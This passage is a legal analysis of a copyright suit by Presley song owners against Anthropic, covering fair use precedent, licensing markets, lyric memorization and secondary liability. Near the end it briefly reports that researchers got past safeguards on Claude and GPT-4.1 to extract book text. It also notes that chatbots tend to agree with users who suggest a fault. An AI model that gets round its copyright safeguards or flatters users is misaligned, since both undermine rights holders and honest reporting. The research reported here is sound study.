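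*Bartz* shows that this kind of tracing is possible. The record in that case included a count of the pirated copies of individual books. For example, Anthropic had three copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, one from each of the three pirate collections. But books are easier to find than songs. Most of the Books3 files had the book's title in the filename, and the other two collections came with catalogs of titles and authors. To find "Return to Sender" in a songbook or a web page, an expert would have to search the text itself.

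The song owners do not need to complete every step to prove that Anthropic copied a lyric. If a file that Anthropic downloaded contained the lyric, Anthropic copied it by downloading the file, even if a filter later deleted the words. The owners need the later steps to prove that Anthropic also trained on the lyric or kept it.

### What Anthropic has admitted about other songs

The first Concord suit provides the best evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on song lyrics. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers say Anthropic admitted that it trained at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of their 499 works, and that it does not deny that its training data included the rest. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic acknowledged in an April 2026 brief that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works.

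The Presley owners can generally use a company's statements against it, including statements from another case. Answers to formal requests for admission are an exception, because they count only in the case where the party gave them. If the admission about 100 works was one of those answers, the Presley owners will have to obtain their own admission.

None of these statements is about the 274 Presley songs, but they make it likely that Anthropic's methods picked up Presley's lyrics too, since Anthropic says the publishers' lyrics arrived as part of a general collection of web text. A collection that included hundreds of other popular songs probably included "Can't Help Falling in Love", but it may not have included every minor song from Presley's films.

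### What Anthropic stored

The song owners use "central library" to mean a permanent, general-purpose store of text that Anthropic kept apart from any one training run. The phrase also appears in *Bartz*. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic put its pirated and purchased books into what it called a "research library" or "generalized data area", and that engineers copied selections from it for training. Anthropic kept books even after deciding never to train on them again. It planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book".

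Those findings are about books, and much less is known about scraped web text. Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in passing that Anthropic may have copied parts of the authors' books on other occasions, such as while copying book reviews, academic papers and blog posts for its central library. This suggests that the library also held text from the web, but neither side had raised the issue and the judge did not rule on it.

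Anthropic had a practical reason to keep scraped text. Cleaning a large part of the web takes a lot of computing, and a company that regularly trains new models would want to reuse the results. But anyone can download Common Crawl again, so Anthropic had less need to keep an unprocessed copy of it than of pages it had collected itself.

PPC Land reports that the publishers allege Anthropic trains each new model from scratch on newly copied data. This could support the library claim if the new copies came from text Anthropic had already stored. If Anthropic scraped the web again each time, it might have discarded the old text. File dates and deletion logs should show which happened.

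The proof that Anthropic stored a lyric therefore depends on where the lyric came from. If the song owners can find it in a book from Library Genesis, they can use the evidence from *Bartz* that Anthropic kept those books indefinitely. For a lyric that came only from websites, they will need new evidence. They will also want to ensure that Anthropic preserves the pirated books. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy them, but a company generally has to keep evidence relevant to a pending or reasonably expected lawsuit.

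### How much proof the song owners need

The song owners need only a plausible claim to survive a motion to dismiss, so they don't have to produce a training record for each song. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted allegations made on information and belief when the defendant held the relevant facts. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell make all their allegations on information and belief, except those about themselves.

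Evidence that some of the songs are in a dataset Anthropic used, along with Anthropic's statements about other lyrics, should be enough for the training claim at this stage. The claim over pirated books is more vulnerable because it depends on what particular books contained. The song owners would have a stronger claim if they could name at least one songbook on Library Genesis and the Presley lyrics in it.

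At trial, the owners must show for each song that Anthropic more likely than not copied it. Evidence about "Return to Sender" would not prove that Anthropic copied "If You Think I Don't Need You". If the owners have no usable evidence for a song by the end of discovery, Anthropic can ask for summary judgment on that song.

Gaps in Anthropic's records could hurt the song owners more than they hurt the authors in *Bartz*. Judge Alsup held the gaps against Anthropic because it was seeking judgment on fair use, which it had to prove. The song owners have to prove copying, so a gap would normally count against them unless Anthropic had improperly lost or withheld the evidence.

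The simplest check would be to search Anthropic's stored data for a distinctive line from each of the 274 songs. Anthropic would probably object to the cost and insist on controlling access. In *Bartz* it said that it could not practicably estimate how many copies it had made of each work, but the song owners need to find only one copy of each lyric. If Anthropic no longer has the relevant files, the owners could use Claude's replies as evidence, as the publishers did in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), where they say Claude returned exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs.

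Anthropic may decide not to contest most of the alleged copying, since its main defense is fair use. If it conceded that it trained on the well-known Presley songs, the factual dispute would narrow to whether it also trained on the obscure ones and what it kept.

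## Whether training on lyrics and keeping them is fair use

If Anthropic copied the lyrics, the result on Count I depends mostly on fair use. Anthropic has a good chance of winning on training, especially if the judge considers training separately from Claude's replies. It would struggle to defend copies from pirated songbooks. The outcome is hardest to predict for lyrics that it scraped from ordinary web pages and kept, because the main ruling against Anthropic was about pirated books.

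The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided whether training a generative AI model is fair use. The judge in the Presley case will probably start with *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which two trial judges in the same court decided in June 2025. Both judges ruled for the AI company on training, but they disagreed about piracy and how much AI could hurt authors.

### The copies Judge Alsup separated in *Bartz*

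The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. Anthropic asked Judge Alsup to treat its whole library as fair use because it would eventually use some of the books to train Claude. He refused and ruled on each use separately, according to Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025).

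| Copies in *Bartz* | Ruling | Closest equivalent in the Presley case |
|---|---|---|
| Books copied to train particular models | Fair use | Lyrics copied in a training run |
| Printed books that Anthropic bought, scanned and kept | Fair use | Lyrics in a songbook that Anthropic bought |
| Pirated books kept in the central library | Not fair use | Lyrics in a songbook from Library Genesis |
| No equivalent | No ruling | Lyrics scraped from websites and kept |

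Judge Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative". He reasoned that Anthropic had used the books to build something that writes new text, not to replace them. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that, on market harm, he found training had not given the public any exact copies or "infringing knockoffs" of the authors' books.

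That last finding limits how much *Bartz* can help Anthropic against the song owners, who allege that Claude gave users infringing copies. The authors in *Bartz* had not alleged this, and Judge Alsup wrote that "this would be a different case" if Claude had done so.

He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and keep the files. Each scan replaced a purchased copy, which Anthropic destroyed. The Authors Guild objects that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions against ReDigi, which ran a market for used digital music, and the Internet Archive, which lent out scanned books. The objection is serious, but both of those defendants passed copies to other people, while Anthropic kept its scans to itself.

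The pirated books were different because Anthropic had never paid for a copy. Judge Alsup treated each download as a substitute for a book Anthropic could have bought. He also stressed that Anthropic had not downloaded the books only for training, since it kept some after deciding never to train on them again. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company trained on the copies at once and then discarded them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so the song owners can cite the remark only as one judge's opinion.

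### The $1.5 billion settlement

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. In July 2025 Judge Alsup allowed the three authors to represent the owners of other books in the two largest pirate collections, which greatly increased what Anthropic could lose. Within weeks, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the nearly 500,000 books.

BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* lists a hearing on the fairness of the deal for April 23, 2026. The court gave the deal final approval in July, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

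The settlement covers Anthropic's past conduct with the listed books. It does not license future training, and the authors did not give up claims over Claude's output. It also ended the case before any appeal, so the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Judge Alsup's reasoning. Anthropic can still argue in the Presley case that he was wrong about the library.

### Lyrics kept from the open web

The library ruling applies well to a pirated songbook, because publishers sell books of Presley's songs and Anthropic could have bought one instead of downloading it from Library Genesis. But the judge in the song owners' case could disagree. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's downloads from shadow libraries together with the training they were for, and found that the piracy did not defeat fair use, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. That argument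 would be harder for Anthropic to make than it was for Meta, because Anthropic kept books it no longer planned to use for training.

By contrast, Anthropic did not avoid buying anything by scraping lyrics from open web pages. Anyone can read the words of "Return to Sender" online without paying, and a browser has to make a temporary copy to display them. A licensed site may have lost some advertising income if Anthropic's crawler did not load its ads, but the amount would be tiny.

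The song owners can answer that a publisher who lets a site display a lyric has not given visitors permission to store it for commercial use. They can also point out that the ruling on purchased books does not help Anthropic, because a scan took the place of a paper book, while a scraped lyric is an additional copy.

Their emphasis on the central library being permanent is less persuasive, because Judge Alsup let Anthropic keep its scans of purchased books indefinitely, even though they were in the same library as the pirated ones. He objected mainly to how Anthropic had acquired the pirated copies.

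Other courts have allowed companies to store complete works for a limited purpose. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation cites in its brief, a federal appeals court ruled for the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin, which had archived students' essays in full to compare new essays with them. Anthropic could argue that it likewise stored web text for a single purpose, training models.

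Whether that is true depends on Anthropic's records. If it reused the same cleaned text to train several models, a judge could reasonably treat storing the text as part of training. If it kept lyrics that its engineers had already decided to exclude from training, those copies would look much more like the pirated books.

### What Anthropic used the lyrics for

In arguing about the purpose of the use, the two sides mainly disagree about how narrowly to define that use. In Concord Music Group's motion, the publishers argue that the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* erred by considering text in general, when *Warhol* requires a court to examine the specific use. The publishers say no evidence links their lyrics to Claude's other abilities.

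Anthropic can answer on practical grounds that nobody could show what most individual texts contributed to a model's abilities, because those abilities come from the combined effect of billions of small adjustments.

But lyrics probably help Claude write lyrics more than they help it write code, because they are full of rhymes, refrains and short lines that few other texts contain. The song owners can therefore reasonably argue that Anthropic used the songs partly to build a tool for writing songs.

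The publishers also say Anthropic's own records are direct evidence that it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them, although they filed much of this material under seal. If the records do show this, they would badly damage Anthropic's claim that lyrics were a byproduct. The Presley owners should ask for the same documents in discovery.

Anthropic's use was commercial. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court said that a judge must weigh how different the new purpose is against the commercial nature of the use. The publishers complain that Judge Alsup did not consider commerciality when he ruled on training, and that Judge Chhabria acknowledged it but gave it no weight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that *Warhol* left the older fair use decisions intact, including *Google v. Oracle*, which Google won despite being highly profitable.

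The US Copyright Office took a middle position in the pre-publication version of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released in May 2025. It concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. The degree depends on how the developer then uses the model, and the Office saw less justification for producing work that appeals to the same audience as the original. It also rejected the comparison between training and human learning, partly because people do not retain perfect copies of everything they read.

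Courts do not have to follow the report, but its approach would suit this case, because a judge could find that training on "All Shook Up" is transformative and that showing a user the complete lyrics is not. This factor probably favors Anthropic on training alone.

### The ruling against ROSS Intelligence

An appeals court has ruled against a company that trained an AI tool on copyrighted text. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers and trained it partly on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court decision. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sells its own legal search service. A trial judge in Delaware ruled against ROSS in February 2025.

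On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed that ROSS's copying was not fair use. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so it did not decide whether a company like Anthropic may train on copyrighted text. The court covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and its decisions do not bind judges in California.

The ruling could still help the song owners. ROSS lost even though its tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court decisions, which nobody owns, and did not display the headnotes. This weakens the argument that a developer is safe as long as its product never shows users the text it copied.

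It matters more for Anthropic that ROSS and Westlaw were selling the same kind of service. The publishers had already relied on this part of the Delaware decision in March, when they argued that Anthropic took lyrics to make it easier to build a tool that supplies lyrics or competing substitutes. That fairly describes what Claude does when someone asks for the words to a song, but it describes Claude as a whole poorly. People do not subscribe to Claude instead of buying Presley songbooks, whereas a law firm might well have chosen ROSS over Westlaw.

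### Creative works, copied whole

The nature of the work favors the song owners. In *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that song lyrics are within the core of copyright protection. Leadsinger sold karaoke machines and wanted to show lyrics on a screen without paying for the right. The court rejected its fair use argument, including the claim that the lyrics helped people learn to sing.

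Anthropic would reply that it wanted the statistical patterns in the lyrics, not their artistry. Meta made a similar argument in *Kadrey*, but Judge Chhabria was not convinced, because patterns of word choice and word order come from the creative choices that copyright protects. However, the Ninth Circuit has said that this factor is usually not very important, and the judges in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* ruled in favor of training even though the books were creative. The factor would matter least for songs like "Run On", where the song owners may not own the old words.

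The amount copied would normally count against Anthropic too, since a training file is likely to contain the whole lyric. Courts make an exception when a transformative use requires complete copies. Google, for instance, won a case over scanning millions of entire books for its book search engine, because it could not search pages it had not scanned. Judge Alsup accepted a similar argument for training.

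Fair use also depends on how much of a copied work users can see. Google Books shows only short extracts from most books still under copyright. Anthropic can cite its guardrails, and the Copyright Office agreed that effective guardrails make it easier to justify copying whole works during training.

Songs are a difficult case for this argument because they are short. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from the manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoir, which ran to more than 200,000 words. That was roughly 0.15%, but the percentage did not decide the case because the memoir was unpublished and the extract included its most newsworthy passages. If Claude gives a user 30 words from a 200-word lyric, that is 15% of the lyric, and those words may well be the chorus. Guardrails that stop Claude from reciting long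 passages of a novel could still let through a large part of "Don't Be Cruel".

### Lost license fees

Market harm is often the most important factor. The test covers potential harm from widespread use, so the song owners do not need to prove that Claude has already cost them money.

Their simplest claim is that Anthropic should have paid for a license to train. Judge Alsup and Judge Chhabria both refused to count unpaid training fees as harm. Anthropic makes the usual objection that counting them is circular. Judge Lee was also doubtful when she denied the publishers a preliminary injunction in March 2025. She wrote that they wanted her to define a market for training licenses while fair use "remains unsettled", according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025).

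The publishers rely on an older line of cases that treats lost license fees differently. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted those fees against Texaco, an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The court avoided circular reasoning by counting only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Texaco could already buy photocopying licenses from a clearinghouse instead of copying for free.

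The Copyright Office favors a similar test for AI. It concluded that unlicensed training should count against a developer when available licenses would meet its needs. Where nobody could realistically license the works, there may be no market to harm. Licenses are more readily available for lyrics than for most web text.

Under this approach, the number and type of actual licensing deals are very important. But if the judge follows *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and finds training transformative, even an active licensing market may not help the song owners.

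### The deals that exist so far

The publishers told Judge Lee that copyright owners had signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers. They named two companies to which they had licensed songs for training, Udio and Klay Vision. The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild argued in a brief supporting the publishers that unauthorized training interferes with owners who are signing such deals, according to Publishers Weekly (2026).

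Several agreements from 2025 and 2026 show what AI companies have been willing to license:

| Agreement | Date | What the AI company gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | News articles, recipes and sports reporting | General AI models and Alexa |
| Three major music publishers and Musixmatch | Autumn 2025 | Compositions, on a trial basis | Music analysis and search tools that do not generate songs |
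| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Music generator |
| Universal, Sony and Warner with Klay Vision | November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Interactive music service |
| Warner Music and Suno | November 2025 | Music from artists and songwriters who agree to take part | Music generator |
| GEMA's PLAI service | Summer 2026 | Songs by its members | Tools for making music |

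None of these is a license to train a text chatbot on lyrics. Most of the music deals are with companies that would find it hard to work with the music industry without a deal. Universal and Warner were also settling lawsuits when they signed with Udio and Suno, which makes those deals weaker evidence of what a willing buyer would pay. The Musixmatch agreements are closer in subject because the company's main business is lyrics, but they exclude generative AI.

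The Times's deal with Amazon is closer in another way, because it shows that a company building general-purpose models will sometimes pay even for text it could read online. Amazon reportedly pays $20 million to $25 million a year, but it also gets a steady supply of new articles, and the owners of "Return to Sender" have nothing similar to offer.

A book deal gives a rough idea of what licensing the lyrics might cost. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal that paid $5,000 per title for three years of AI training, split equally between author and publisher. At that price per song, the 274 Presley songs would cost $1.37 million. A lyric is hundreds of times shorter than a book, so the real price would probably be much lower unless the owners could charge extra for famous songs.

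A German case may encourage more deals, because it gives chatbot developers that operate in Germany a reason to start paying for lyrics. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, which its models had memorized and could reproduce. GEMA, which brought the case, wants AI companies to buy licenses. Germany has no general fair use defense, so the decision offers little guidance to an American judge.

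### Replacing lyrics sites

The song owners have better evidence of a market for displaying lyrics. The publishers license lyrics to LyricFind and Musixmatch, to sites such as Genius, and to Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook and YouTube. LyricFind and Musixmatch in turn supply lyrics to other businesses, including Google.

Google's example is awkward for Anthropic because Google also runs a general-purpose tool, yet it uses licensed lyrics when it shows a song's words on its search results page. If Claude gives a user the same words without a license, the song owners lose a fee that others already pay in an established market. Judge Alsup's objection to training fees does not apply, because showing a lyric to someone who wants to read it is not a transformative use.

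Anthropic cites an expert analysis of interest in online lyrics, but that analysis reflects present conditions, in which Claude has guardrails and many people still use search engines. Under the legal test, courts also consider what would happen if every chatbot offered lyrics without paying for them. Google would then seem to have little reason to keep buying them.

The weakness in this argument is that it is about Claude's replies, and training on "Can't Help Falling in Love" does not by itself draw anyone away from a lyrics site. The song owners have to persuade the judge to consider the training and the replies together, or show that Claude still reproduces enough of their lyrics to matter.

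The publishers also license lyrics for adapted versions, including remixes, karaoke, greeting cards and merchandise. Presley's best-known songs seem well suited to this, and a shop that once paid for a line of "Love Me Tender" on a birthday card might now ask a chatbot for a slightly altered one. The owners may have little licensing income to lose on the minor film songs on the list.

### Competition from generated songs

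The last kind of market harm is what Judge Chhabria called market dilution. A model trained on lyrics can write new ones very quickly, and those songs could compete with human work even if none of them copies or infringes. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a short entry in its index of fair use cases, summarizes his reasoning under the heading of "indirect substitution."

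*Kadrey* was a suit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, over Meta's Llama models. Judge Chhabria wrote that no use other than AI training had "anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works", according to Legal Newsline. He criticized Judge Alsup for dismissing this danger and rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, since a child who learns to write cannot produce millions of books. He also disagreed with Meta's suggestion that making developers pay would harm the public interest.

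Meta still won. The authors had barely raised dilution and had no real evidence of it, while Meta produced data showing that Llama had not hurt their sales. Judge Chhabria said that authors with better evidence would often win, and he limited his decision to the thirteen plaintiffs.

Future plaintiffs will need much more evidence. According to Mass Law Blog, they would have to show that the defendant's own model can produce full works of the same kind, that those works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the originals. The owners of the Presley songs would need evidence that people listen to songs with lyrics by Claude instead of Presley's.

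The publishers have started to collect such evidence. At the October 21 hearing in the first Concord suit, their lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, EconoTimes reports. That is about 650 a day. It shows that people use Claude to write songs, but many of the requests were probably for jokes, school assignments or birthdays.

Figures from streaming services suggest that there is a lot of AI music but, so far, not much demand for it. Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new uploads, but that they accounted for only about 0.5% of streams. Music generators such as Suno probably made most of these tracks, and it would be difficult to find out how many had lyrics written by Claude.

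Dilution is probably a weaker argument for the Presley owners than for publishers with living songwriters. Judge Chhabria himself thought that AI-generated novels would do little harm to sales of Agatha Christie's books but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Presley's songs are like Christie's novels in this respect. People play "Can't Help Falling in Love" because they already know it, so a new love song in the same style is a poor substitute.

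The Presley owners would also have to connect the harm to their own lyrics. A version of Claude trained on the same data without these 274 songs could probably still write a passable rock and roll song.

It is also uncertain whether dilution counts at all. Judge Chhabria and the Copyright Office think it does. In a report that the publishers quote, the Office warned that AI could dilute markets "for works of the same kind as in their training data", but it admitted that the theory was new. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Judge Alsup reject the theory. The Ninth Circuit will probably have to settle the question.

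### The October hearings before Judge Lee

Judge Lee has considered most of these arguments in the first Concord suit, and her views sounded different at two hearings. On October 21, 2026, she appeared open to the defense that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might also be fair use, and she wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

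She also pressed the publishers on market harm, asking how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their own songs is at risk, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, argued that the publishers had not identified any specific harm from Claude or another language model.

Her comment about mash-ups is surprising given *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). That case was about a book that combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*, and its creators called it a mash-up. The Ninth Circuit held that it was not fair use. The book borrowed Dr. Seuss's work without commenting on it, and its creators had not shown that it would not harm the market for licensed adaptations.

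That decision binds Judge Lee, but some altered lyrics could still be lawful. A version of "Don't Be Cruel" that makes fun of the song could be a parody, which the Supreme Court has said can be fair use even when it is sold. A version that keeps most of the words but changes the subject to a dog would look more like the *Star Trek* book. If Claude borrows only a phrase or the general style, the result may not infringe at all.

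She was less sympathetic on October 30, when she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery". Law360 reports that her "overarching concern" was the lack of clear answers about categories of output. PayAuthors had listed the hearing as being about expert evidence, which may matter for market harm. Anthropic relies on experts for its claims about online lyrics and its guardrails, so it would find it harder to meet its burden of proof if she excluded them.

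Her concern about categories makes sense because the answer on fair use differs between them. The publishers complain about exact lyrics that users requested, lyrics that appeared in response to other prompts, and new lyrics that compete with theirs. Exact copies are the hardest for Anthropic to defend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is illegal. New lyrics in a familiar style are the easiest to defend, unless the judge accepts the dilution theory.

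The court does not appear to have ruled on the summary judgment motions. The November 4 dismissal that Law360 reported was in the second Concord suit, and the motions that led to it did not challenge the training claim.

A ruling that mostly favors Anthropic could still help the Presley owners. If Judge Lee found that training was fair use but exact copies in Claude's replies were not, the owners could focus on finding replies that copy their own songs. She could also deny both sides' motions because the facts about market harm are still in dispute. Fair use in the first Concord suit would then go to trial, and the judge in the Presley case might have to decide the question without her answer.

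## Whether Claude reproduces the songs and who is responsible

The song owners allege, only on information and belief, that Claude's responses copy all 274 songs. They have not yet made public a response that copies any of them, and the examples in their complaint come from other lawsuits. Claude probably retains the lyrics of Presley's best-known songs. It is less certain that current versions reproduce those lyrics for users, or that Anthropic is directly liable when they do.

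### What Claude's opinion of its own lyrics can prove

In one of the borrowed examples, from Round Hill's suit, Claude rewrote some of Round Hill's lyrics and then judged its own versions too close to the originals.

The exchange is embarrassing for Anthropic, but a language model's comment on its own work is weak evidence. Claude produces the comment like any other text, by predicting a plausible continuation. It has no record of its training text to consult, and chatbots tend to agree with users who suggest that something is wrong. Whether two lyrics are too similar is also a question for the court, and a jury can compare them directly.

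The comment may still be useful because, if Claude can recognize a near-copy after writing it, Anthropic could presumably have had a model check replies before users saw them. The comment might also be evidence that Claude had retained the originals, unless the user had pasted them into the conversation. But it doesn't show what Claude does with the 274 Presley songs.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. A tester could ask a current version of Claude for each song, save the full reply with the date and the model's name, and compare it with the lyric. The tester would need to turn off web search, because Claude might otherwise copy the words from a page it had just opened, which wouldn't be evidence about its training. Testing all 274 songs would take perhaps a few days, so the lack of even one example is noticeable. Claude's guardrails may have blocked the tests, or Busch may have filed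 quickly, using material from his earlier complaints.

### Why models retain famous lyrics

Training on hundreds of copies of a famous lyric repeatedly pushes a model's weights in the same direction until the model can continue the song from its opening line, whereas a single copy of an obscure lyric usually has little lasting effect on the weights.

Developers delete duplicates partly to prevent this, but duplicate lyrics are hard to find. Sites differ in punctuation, line breaks and whether they write out every chorus, so software that looks for exact duplicates will miss many copies of "Can't Help Falling in Love".

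*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training text, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

To measure memorization, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage from its training text and check whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) counted a passage as memorized if the model got the next 50 tokens right. A token is a word or part of one, so 50 tokens are roughly 38 words. The paper found more memorization in larger models, for passages that appeared more often in the training text, and with longer openings. A model therefore has no single memorization rate, because the result depends on how much of the passage the tester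 supplies.

A passage that just meets the 50-token standard is about 38 words long, which is a trivial part of a novel but nearly a fifth of a 200-word lyric.

A chatbot can answer the same request in different ways, so a newer method measures how likely the model is to produce a given passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token extracts at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

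Anyone can download Llama's weights, which makes Llama easier to study than Claude. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial models through the access companies sell to customers. They measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they could recover in long, nearly exact passages.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
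|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The song owners can cite the Claude result to argue that guardrails hide memorized text without removing it from the model. Anthropic can cite the same result to argue that an ordinary user would not have seen the book. It can also point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and that the company has released several generations of Claude since.

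These findings are about books, but they make it likely that Claude retains some of the Presley lyrics. The difference between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* suggests that retention may vary from song to song. "All Shook Up" is probably in the model in some form, but a minor film song with few copies online may not be, even if Anthropic trained on it.

### The history of the guardrails

Universal, Concord and ABKCO complained about Claude's replies when they first sued in October 2023. Some of their examples came from requests for lyrics by title, but others did not. When a tester asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, for instance, Claude returned lines from Don McLean's "American Pie".

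The publishers have given two accounts of when Anthropic's copyright guardrails began. According to PayAuthors, they said in their March 2026 motion that Anthropic added them only after being sued. But in their April 2025 complaint, they said the company had adopted limited guardrails before the suit because it had detected specific infringements. Both could be true if the early filters were weak or had a broader purpose. The publishers had a reason to stress each version, since early guardrails suggest that Anthropic knew about the problem and late ones suggest that it didn't care.

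The agreement that Judge Lee approved in January 2025 covers both existing and new models. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must then investigate. The agreement also removed Claude's replies from the dispute over a preliminary injunction. In March 2025, Judge Lee wrote that it had "addressed and resolved" that part of the request, as quoted in Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025). Her refusal of the injunction therefore concerned only training, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)* notes, and did not endorse Claude's output.

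The owners of the Presley songs cannot enforce the agreement because they are not parties to it, but they may still benefit from it. If the filters are designed to catch lyrics in general, they should catch Presley's too. If they compare each reply with a list of songs, the benefit depends largely on whether the Presley songs are on the list, and the owners should ask about this in discovery.

### Judge Lee's October 2025 ruling

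In her first ruling on liability for users' conduct, on March 26, 2025, Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' secondary infringement claims because they had not identified any user who had infringed. Loeb & Loeb report that alleging that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for the lyrics was not enough. She did accept that the publishers had adequately alleged a direct financial benefit to Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025).

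The publishers rewrote the claims and used the guardrails as evidence of what Anthropic knew. They made four allegations:

- Anthropic adopted guardrails before the suit because it had found Claude producing their lyrics.
- It collected users' prompts and Claude's replies, including some with their lyrics, to improve the guardrails.
- It received a notice each time a user's prompt triggered a guardrail.
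- It studied how users tried to avoid the guardrails and when the guardrails failed.

On October 6, 2025, Judge Lee let the claims proceed. She found that these allegations supported an inference that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements by users (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). Anthropic said the allegations were "not true", and she left that dispute for a later stage.

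The judge decided only that the publishers had a plausible claim. Complete Music Update overstated this when it reported she had ruled that Anthropic's safety features "prove" the company knew what users were doing.

A copyright filter also does not prove that a company knows about its users' infringement. If the company installed the filter as a precaution, it shows only that the company foresaw a risk. The publishers' stronger allegations were about the notices and the stored conversations, from which Anthropic would have learned about particular lyrics. The Presley owners would need to show that Anthropic received similar information about their songs.

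### If Anthropic makes the copy

In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about property photographs on a real estate website, the Ninth Circuit explained how to prove that the defendant itself made a copy. The copyright owner needs evidence that the defendant selected the material, instigated the copying, or controlled it in some way beyond generally operating its service.

The song owners have arguments on all three points. Anthropic chose the training text, decided how to train the model on it, and designed the guardrails that determine which replies reach users. Zillow, by contrast, mostly displayed photographs that other people had supplied.

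Anthropic can reply that it did not choose the song or the moment. Its systems respond automatically to millions of people, and nothing would have happened without the user's request. This argument is reasonable when someone deliberately requests the full lyrics of "Return to Sender", and stronger when the person has worked hard to get around the guardrails.

The argument that the user is responsible is much weaker in a case like the Buddy Holly request. If a user asks for an original love song and Claude returns most of "Can't Help Falling in Love", the user has not chosen to copy anything and may not recognize the words. Anthropic would then be the more natural party to hold responsible. The owners should therefore look for replies that include their lyrics when the user didn't ask for them, as well as test requests that name a song.

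The owners should be able to prove copying fairly easily where rewritten lyrics change only a few words. Songs that share only Presley's style or a subject, such as a lonely hotel, are probably not worth including in the lawsuit.

### If users make the copy

If the court decides that users make the copies, the song owners would have to add a claim for secondary infringement. Seven months before the owners sued, the Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win.

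In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026, the Court held that an internet provider's knowledge of its customers' piracy was not enough for contributory infringement. The copyright owner must show that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, by proving that it either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

The decision undercuts Judge Lee's October 2025 ruling. She had applied an older Ninth Circuit test, under which a company could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and did not take simple measures available to it to prevent further damage. Evidence that Anthropic learned of infringing users through its guardrails fits that test well. After *Cox*, the same evidence would not be enough. The guardrails could even help Anthropic, because a company that tries to block lyrics does not appear to want its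 users to copy them.

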